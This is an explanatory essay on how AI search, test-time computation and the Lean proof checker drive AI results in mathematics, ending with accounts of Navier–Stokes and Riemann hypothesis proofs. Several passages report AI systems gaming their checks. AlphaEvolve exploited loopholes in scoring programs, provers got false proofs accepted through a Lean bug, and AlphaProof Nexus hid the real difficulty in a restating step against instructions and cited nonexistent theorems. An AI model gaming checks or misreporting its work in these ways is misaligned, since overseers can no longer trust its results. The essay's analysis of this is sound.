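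A short program can describe a large and highly regular object, while most messy, mediocre objects have no short description, so searching among programs steers the process towards regular solutions. Asking a language model for a new program is slow compared with changing one number in an arrangement, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may test millions of candidates. Programs that make big, rough improvements tend to do well early, and ones that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

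In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. The team chose both solved and unsolved problems, so a match sometimes meant rediscovering an answer that was already the best possible. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

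One improvement concerned the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a certain finite space that contains a line in every direction. For a space with *p* points along each of three axes, where *p* is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of

¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points. When *p* is 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, so the gain was only in the small remainder. Google's Deep Think model then proved that AlphaEvolve's formula was right, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

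Human knowledge affected the results. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only weak solutions. When the researchers told it that a better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, it improved at once and eventually matched the known result. They also found that experts in a problem's subject got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. Users also had to design the scoring program carefully, because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited its loopholes. For example, a program that checks whether a function is positive by testing only selected points can give a high score to a function that is negative between them.

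AlphaEvolve works best when a slightly better object gets a slightly better score, so that the search can improve step by step. The 300 switches wired to a single lamp would give it no intermediate scores to follow. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that mathematicians had not had time to find, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

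### Reasoning in ordinary prose

A language model can also search by writing out an approach and, when it runs into a difficulty, going back to try another, sometimes over a very long text. This requires no scoring program or translation into Lean, and the model can use any idea it learned in training. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver, an advanced version of Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad using this method.

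The weakness is that the model has to detect its own mistakes. A SAT solver's contradiction is certain, and AlphaProof cannot continue from a step that Lean rejects, but a model writing prose can build many pages on a false statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind study of problems posed by Paul Erdős in which graders judged 200 of a model's proposed solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". A second model can review the work, but Jiang and colleagues point out that its criticism is weaker evidence than a proof checker's result.

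The two approaches have since grown closer. Aarhus University notes that the strongest systems of both kinds are now usually built around general language models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to AlphaProof. In its simplest version, a language model drafts a Lean proof with gaps and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. The full version can also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared collection of drafts, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

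Its work on Erdős problem 125 shows how the language model and AlphaProof work together. The problem concerns two groups of numbers: those that need only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those that need only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number from each group make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any limit. The language model guessed that they do not and broke the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the fourth, which contained the real difficulty. The model then divided that part into smaller claims, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4. After several more revisions, AlphaProof proved the rest.

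### What extra computation buys

Test-time computation is computation spent on one problem after training has finished. Its value depends on what guides the search. For example, AlphaZero and Stockfish both played better with more time per move, but AlphaZero improved faster.

The most detailed measurements come from AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues tested it with increasing amounts of computation on past non-geometry Olympiad problems, problems from the Putnam competition for university students, and miniF2F, an easier collection of school competition problems. The first two rows of the table show ordinary search, and the last two include training on variants.

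| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 97.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 99.6% |

From top to bottom, computation grows 360,000-fold and the share of Olympiad problems solved rises by 25 percentage points, or about 1.4 points for each doubling. Hubert and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which reason in prose, also improved with the logarithm of computation. With logarithmic improvement, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying computation by the same factor. The final tenfold increase gave AlphaProof only 4.4 more points on the Olympiad problems but 10.6 on the Putnam ones, while the easy collection had almost no room for improvement. Results also varied by subject. With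 training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

AlphaEvolve found good solutions sooner when it ran on 20 processor threads instead of two, but it made more calls to the language model. On an easy test problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also saw runs that used only the strongest model do worse than runs that sometimes used a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches. This supports Litt's worry about copies that think alike, and suggests that variety can help even when the average idea gets worse.

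Additional attempts eventually achieve little. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems, allowing up to 3,000 rounds of work on each, and it solved nine. In a sample of the failures, the model often moved the whole difficulty into a supposedly minor step that just restated the problem, even when told not to. Some drafts relied on published theorems that did not exist.

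The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to simpler systems. The basic loop of a language model and Lean solved all nine, though each added attempt helped less. It was cheaper than the full version on most of them but cost two to five times as much on two hard ones. Neither AlphaProof's tree search on its own nor the basic loop with smaller language models solved any. These results show that a stronger language model could replace most of the full version's machinery. Because the test included only problems the full version had already solved, it does not show how many of the other 344 the basic loop might have solved.

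Other results from the same period support this conclusion. AlphaProof's best score on the Putnam problems was 56.1%, but *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two newer systems built around language models had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 competition. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's general models with soon solving many more Erdős problems than the earlier nine, and OpenAI's internal Astra model with ten results on long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

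## Why proof checkers let mathematics absorb computation

AlphaProof could work on one problem for days without supervision because Lean rejected every invalid step. Whether a thousand attempts are more useful than ten depends largely on how reliable the checker is.

### How Lean works

A Lean file consists mainly of definitions, statements and proofs. A statement and its proof can fit on one line:

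`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows. The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves that two things are equal if they are identical after Lean applies the definitions of 1, 2 and addition. Here they are, so Lean accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, Lean would report an error.

Longer proofs build on earlier ones. The next line proves that the order in which one adds two natural numbers makes no difference:

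`example (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The proof only cites a theorem from Lean's library, `Nat.add_comm`, and applies it to *a* and *b*. The important library for research mathematics is Mathlib, which more than 770 people have helped write. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Mathlib contains over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. Without it, someone writing a proof about prime numbers would first have to build up several centuries of mathematics. According to Lean's website, AI contributors to a project called Tau Ceti now write and review a further library on top of Mathlib, following plans that people draw up.

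People rarely write out every step of a long proof. They use tactics, which are programs that try to fill in part of it. Lean translates whatever a tactic or an AI produces into a complete proof in a very simple language, then passes it to the kernel, the small program that checks it. In that language a proof is an expression, and every expression has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the proof's type from its parts and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement the user wrote.

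As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, this means nobody has to trust the tactics. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but if it produces a wrong one, the kernel rejects it. The same goes for an AI model, however often it makes things up. People do have to trust the kernel and the logic behind it, which normally rests on three standard axioms. The kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions. Hindustan Times notes that versions exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

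### From attempts to results

Suppose that each attempt by a model to prove a certain theorem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.001, a hundred attempts give about a 10% chance of a proof, a thousand give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. Without a checker, a model that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 would be useless, because a mathematician would have to read hundreds of bad proofs to find the good one. Lean rejects the bad proofs using only computer time, so the human work stays the same whether the model needs ten attempts or ten thousand. This lets mathematicians use large amounts of computation to prove theorems.

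The formula is too optimistic for a collection of problems, because some are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small 2024 model that solves contest problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model mostly had trouble with the same ones. Where *p* is practically zero, more attempts don't help, and solving the problem takes a better model or a better idea.

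### When the checker makes mistakes

Outside formal mathematics, most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose that one accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, and that *p* is again 0.001. Out of a million attempts, 1,000 are right and 999,000 are wrong. The checker accepts all of the first group and 9,990 of the second, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

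*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more attempts can't raise the share. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and points out that weaker models fare worse. With the same checker, 99% of the accepted answers would be right for a problem that the model solves half the time. To reach 99% when *p* is 0.001, the checker could accept only about one in every 100,000 wrong answers. Hard problems therefore need much better checkers than easy ones, and they also need the most attempts.

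Iyengar derives the chance that a system ends up with a right answer if it picks one of the accepted answers at random. It is the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. With *p* at 0.001, the results are:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
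| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

One would hardly notice the second checker's flaw in ten attempts, but over ten thousand attempts it wastes nearly all of the computation.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in computer programming, where programs are usually checked with a set of tests, each with an input and the expected output. The researchers had models of different strengths write many solutions to short programming tasks, kept those that passed the standard tests, and then ran these on a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its apparently correct programs failed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that passed the standard tests turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the tests missed because they contained no decimals.

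For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Models solve the easy tasks within the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception because a proof checker doesn't accept wrong proofs.

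*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) later found similar plateaus in 185 collections of answers from which a scoring program picked the best. In the median case, accuracy was within about three percentage points of its peak after only ten answers. Choosing the most common answer doesn't solve the problem either. With Iyengar's small model, that method's accuracy stayed near 43% on the contest problems, even when the samples included at least one right answer for 98% of them. A panel of AI judges doesn't solve it either, because the judges make the same mistakes. On another set of contest problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

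Many of the models in these experiments were small or are now old. A better model raises *p* and therefore the ceiling, but there is still a ceiling if the checker is flawed. AlphaProof had no such ceiling, and its Putnam score was still rising at the largest amount of computation that Hubert and colleagues tried.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. Mistakes are easy to make here, partly because some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula containing *n* − 1 may therefore have an unintended meaning when *n* is 0.

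Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used collections of Lean problems for such faults. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings in about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately. Many warnings were false alarms, but for 398 the programs certified a serious fault, such as a statement with a counterexample. Other faults needed a human reader to find them. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the cases of equality. Another contained assumptions that contradicted each other, so Lean could prove anything from them.

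These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose faulty statements made them impossible to prove. Two AI provers solved none of them, but once the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is weaker than intended can raise the score, and it can also produce a false breakthrough. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, settled Erdős problem 124 by proving a formal version that nobody had noticed was easier than what Erdős had meant.

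Software around the kernel can have loopholes too. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even when the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Developers train such models by rewarding them for every accepted proof, so the models will tend to learn any way of getting a false proof accepted.

Translation is a bigger problem than bugs. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal statement differed from the one in words for more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, one of the collections used to test AlphaProof. They then had AI systems translate problems from words into Lean and prove them. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for the translation and 69% for the proofs, which would suggest about 67% for the two together. When people checked that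 each proof answered the original question, the best combination reached about 36%. One reason was that AI judges had rated 97% of one system's translations as correct, while human experts accepted only about 66%. Another was that many formal statements in the benchmark were easier than the original problems.

An AI judge of translations is thus an imperfect checker, and this limits the results even if the kernel that follows it is perfect. For an important theorem, people still have to read the statement themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, without hidden gaps or extra axioms.

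Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but people had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work. Famous conjectures are therefore relatively safe from misstatement. The risk is greater when an AI writes both a theorem and several new definitions for it, because a mistake in any definition can change what the theorem means.

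### Proofs that nobody has read

Lean checks a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 by the same rules it would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues stress that a checked proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. It also doesn't help anyone understand why the result is true.

Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximately good solutions to certain problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the messages she sent him that night. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she wrote. The proof paper relied on earlier work in a way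 that known results seemed to rule out, and it didn't explain why this was possible. She could not read it without AI, and had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to work out what one central component did from claims scattered through the text.

By the end of the month, Moshkovitz could explain the proof to other specialists. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that she had spent nearly all her time on it, working with Astra and with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. In her summary of the talk, she gives a "mental map" of the proof, traces its novelty to a new kind of code, and shows where that code fits into a familiar style of argument. She also identifies two ingredients that may be useful elsewhere. The Lean certificate had established on the first day that the conjecture was true, but it contained none of this explanation.

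People who regard understanding as part of mathematics have this sort of gain in mind. Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas in the new papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He quotes a comparison from the magazine Quanta, in which reading an AI proof is like being teleported to a mountain top in fog, without learning anything about the route or the surrounding country. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter defending similar values after an earlier AI proof.

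For some purposes, though, it is enough to know that a statement is true. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what in a computer system. Its customers need the rules to work, but they don't need the proof to be elegant. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples answered Graham's question even though nobody could read it. Other mathematicians can also use a checked theorem in their own proofs without knowing its proof, as the second example above did with `Nat.add_comm`.

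In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the computer scientists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra propose that leading conferences accept short papers with new definitions, questions or theories, in which a Lean certificate replaces the proofs. But they don't think knowing what is true would be enough. They imagine researchers in 1965 with a machine that could determine whether a fast method exists for any computational problem. The researchers would still have asked why some problems have one and others don't, and they would have needed a theory to answer. On this view, a proof that is only a step towards an explanation can remain unread, but somebody has to supply the explanation.

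People may come to have less practical reason to understand proofs. Aaronson concedes that they could leave understanding and applying the new ideas to AI, and then the main reason to study a proof would be curiosity. For now, explaining a proof takes much longer than producing one. Several leading experts spent weeks on the Unique Games proof, with help from AI, and it was one of 372 results.

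## The largest runs: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. That autumn AI settled two more, which experts had tried to solve for generations. The Week's *Proof* recalls that the Fields Medal winner Alain Connes had once called these problems "totally inaccessible to computers". OpenAI published figures for the computation behind the first result, and Alpöge described who contributed what to the second, so we can ask how much of the success came from computation.

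### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity, or internal friction, and **f** any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (**u**·∇)**u** lets a flow stretch and squeeze itself, which can concentrate the motion in a smaller and smaller space, while viscosity spreads the motion out.

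The prize problem is whether viscosity always prevents a breakdown. If it doesn't, a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed within a finite time, which is called a singularity or blowup. The official description contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to statements A and B, every smooth flow stays smooth forever if there is no outside force. According to C and D, some smooth flow breaks down, possibly with the help of a smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills infinite space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

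A proof of C therefore solves the problem under the official rules, even if it leaves open whether a fluid's motion can break down without an external force.

### What people had already worked out

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the modern work on blowup to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo studied the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity). They simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found signs of a singularity at the boundary. Most researchers then took the same approach, simulating a promising flow and proving that the computer's errors were too small to matter.

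Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, worked without computers. They built a flow in layers, adding small, fast ripples to a slower motion. As Tao (2026) explains, the slow motion amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect it. Just before the blowup, the ripples come to dominate the flow and become the base for a finer layer. Infinitely many layers fit into a finite time, and together they produce a singularity. By 2023 the pair had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the construction needed an outside force that was too rough to satisfy the rules of the prize.

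In June 2026 this approach looked better than AI. Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, reported new results that challenged AI's promise for such problems and pointed to "a more human path". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already trying to extend the layering method using AI models from several companies. Buckmaster said progress had been slow for most of the year, but by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

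### Ten thousand agents

On 1 September researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new internal model for four days, and it was already doing far better than its predecessors on mathematical tests. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they then set the model to work on all the open prize problems and a few others, as teams of agents. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps towards a goal. The researchers divided the agents into groups, and each agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages only within its group. Some groups tried to prove statement A or B, and others C or D.

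The researchers also posed some problems they expected to be easier. One was whether the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the equations can. This surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on in new instructions. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

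A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an older and weaker model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about as much text as a million books of 100,000 words each.

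Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems together would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million, more than six times the prize.

Many copies of a model may all get stuck at the same place. Working in separate groups helped with this problem, because each group could develop its own approach before hearing about the others'. When the groups later shared their work, a partial result from one could help the rest. The agents also worked alone for much of the time, producing about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

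It is much less clear that the job needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI's account describes no run with fewer agents for comparison. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. The Euler problem, also a famous open one, took at most 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of that.

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of finding out about his progress with Alpöge and adopting their method. OpenAI denied having seen their unpublished work and acknowledged that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

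### What breaks down, and what does not

OpenAI's proof begins with a fluid at rest. A smooth outside force sets it moving, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, becoming thinner and longer. The fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D.

It would be easy to produce a blowup if the force didn't have to be smooth. One could choose any motion of an incompressible fluid that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation above, and solve for **f**. Normally the force would then become infinite too, and we would learn nothing interesting about fluids. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

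Many mathematicians cared more about the case with no outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper, again produced with the help of AI, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed without one. This is stronger than OpenAI's result because statements C and D allow the force to be zero, so a breakdown without a force also satisfies them, while a breakdown with a force doesn't settle the unforced case. It also contradicts the idea behind A and B. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, a record of calculations for others to check. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted a few days later that the two had not yet released it.

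None of this makes fluid simulations more accurate or less expensive. A simulation computes what a particular flow, such as the air around a wing, will do next, whereas the blowup proofs show that, for at least one very special flow, the equations eventually break down.

Real water never reaches infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop describing the fluid before its speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine, the result therefore has no immediate practical consequences. It does point to a limit of simulation, because the shrinking vortex eventually becomes smaller than the gaps between the points at which any given simulation calculates the flow, and the simulation can no longer follow it.

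### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to any limit *x*. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for *x* = 1,000,000. There are 78,498 primes, and the formula predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large this error can ever become. If it is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

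√*x* × ln *x* / (8π),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million the limit is about 550.

Each non-trivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error. The zero is a complex number, and the height of its wave grows like *x* raised to the power of the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis places all these zeros on the line where the real part is ½, which would keep the height of every wave to about √*x*. The generalized hypothesis extends this to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes of particular kinds, such as those whose last digit is 7.

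Mathematicians had long been able to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* identifies Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of that statement as Alpöge's starting point. To show that a certain equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

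You can show that a polynomial has a repeated zero by checking that its derivative is also zero at that point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so for more than fifty years nobody could adapt Stepanov's argument to ordinary primes.

### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", an advance that OpenAI announced that day, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It ends on 16 November with the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In his note accompanying the proof, Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two very different ideas that both worked in a toy version of the problem. He then guided Claude to a realistic setting that resembled the toy one.

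There they replaced repeated zeros with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one repetition, and the proof applies the lifts in a long chain. Claude suggested the chain's length. Controlling a weighted count of the primes up to *X* takes about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for a count up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said that there were tens of others like it.

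By his own account, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did most of the hardest mathematics within it. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

He published the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with 17,374,215 lines. That is almost 400,000 lines per day from the first entry in the timeline to publication. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked that the final theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof made no extra assumptions. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof used the definition already in Mathlib and only the three standard axioms. Two checkers written independently of Lean's kernel accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes.

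Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the faster checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute's prize will take longer because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

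Alpöge himself said that the code was "full of garbage". Zvi's *AI #196* reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%. The original 17 million lines are therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

### A rival proof without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years. Masullo was aiming at an even broader version of the hypothesis by a completely different method. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) described the work as "all human, with no AI". The plan had been to improve the text at Stanford University for another year before announcing it.

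The draft does not yet contain a proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* points to a note on page 522 where Masullo reminds himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after the release, Vakil added that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, at first considered the draft credible and without major gaps. A few days later, *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社, reported that Conrad said the draft was undergoing major revision. The article also mentioned a key calculation that might be wrong.

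If Masullo can repair it, he will have shown that one person could settle the hypothesis without AI. AI would still have settled it first, but the hypothesis could no longer serve as an example of a problem that humans were unable to solve on their own.

### Why forecasters were surprised

Hardly anyone expected the proof in 2026. In mid-October, five weeks before it appeared, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for the 2040s in July and still for 2035 just before the announcement. Claude, asked about the following 40 days, put the chance at 0.05%.

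Some forecasters did better. In December 2024 Daniel Litt accepted an even bet that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost. One event can't show that a forecast of 10% was unreasonable, but Tao's date was wrong by 24 years.

Tao explained his caution in March by saying that mathematicians expected a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility well, since the proof uses Stepanov's argument from one area but replaces its central device with a substitute from another. Tao may therefore have judged correctly what the problem required but expected it to take longer before a model could help supply it.

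### How much was computation?

The Week quotes a complaint by Sophia Chen in Wired that OpenAI approached Navier–Stokes with "brute force". The phrase describes the run's cost better than its method, since the agents did not work through a list of possible proofs or flows. Bubeck acknowledged that their solution resembled the method Alpöge and Buckmaster were using, and Quanta Magazine traces both teams' work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The two Spanish mathematicians had been unable to make the force smooth. Thousands of agents could try different ways of arranging the cancellation, and the computation let them make those attempts in four days instead of several years.

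People decided where to direct the computation. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, covered all four statements, moved the agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and organised the exchange of findings between groups. These decisions required far less mathematics than Alpöge's choice of approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so Navier–Stokes is the better example of AI working with little expert guidance. But the agents could read the human literature, so they did not start from nothing.

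Better models also made a large difference, though their effect can't be measured precisely in either case. In the summer, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced only a partial result, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. By November, Alpöge was choosing the direction and OpenAI had published the Stepanov determinant. The model may also have improved. Any of these changes could explain why the later attempt succeeded.

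Separating them would require giving an older model the same hints and a hundred times the computation, then checking whether it found the proof. Nobody has reported doing this for either problem. The AlphaProof Nexus experiments came closest, but they used much easier questions, and the smaller language models failed on those.

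## How often AI solves open problems, and at what cost

The proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis show that AI can solve problems of that difficulty, but not how often it tries and fails. A company that attempts a thousand problems and announces ten solutions can look as successful as one that attempts ten and solves them all. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Over the following months, several groups reported how many problems AI had attempted as well as how many it had solved.

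### Four thousand problems

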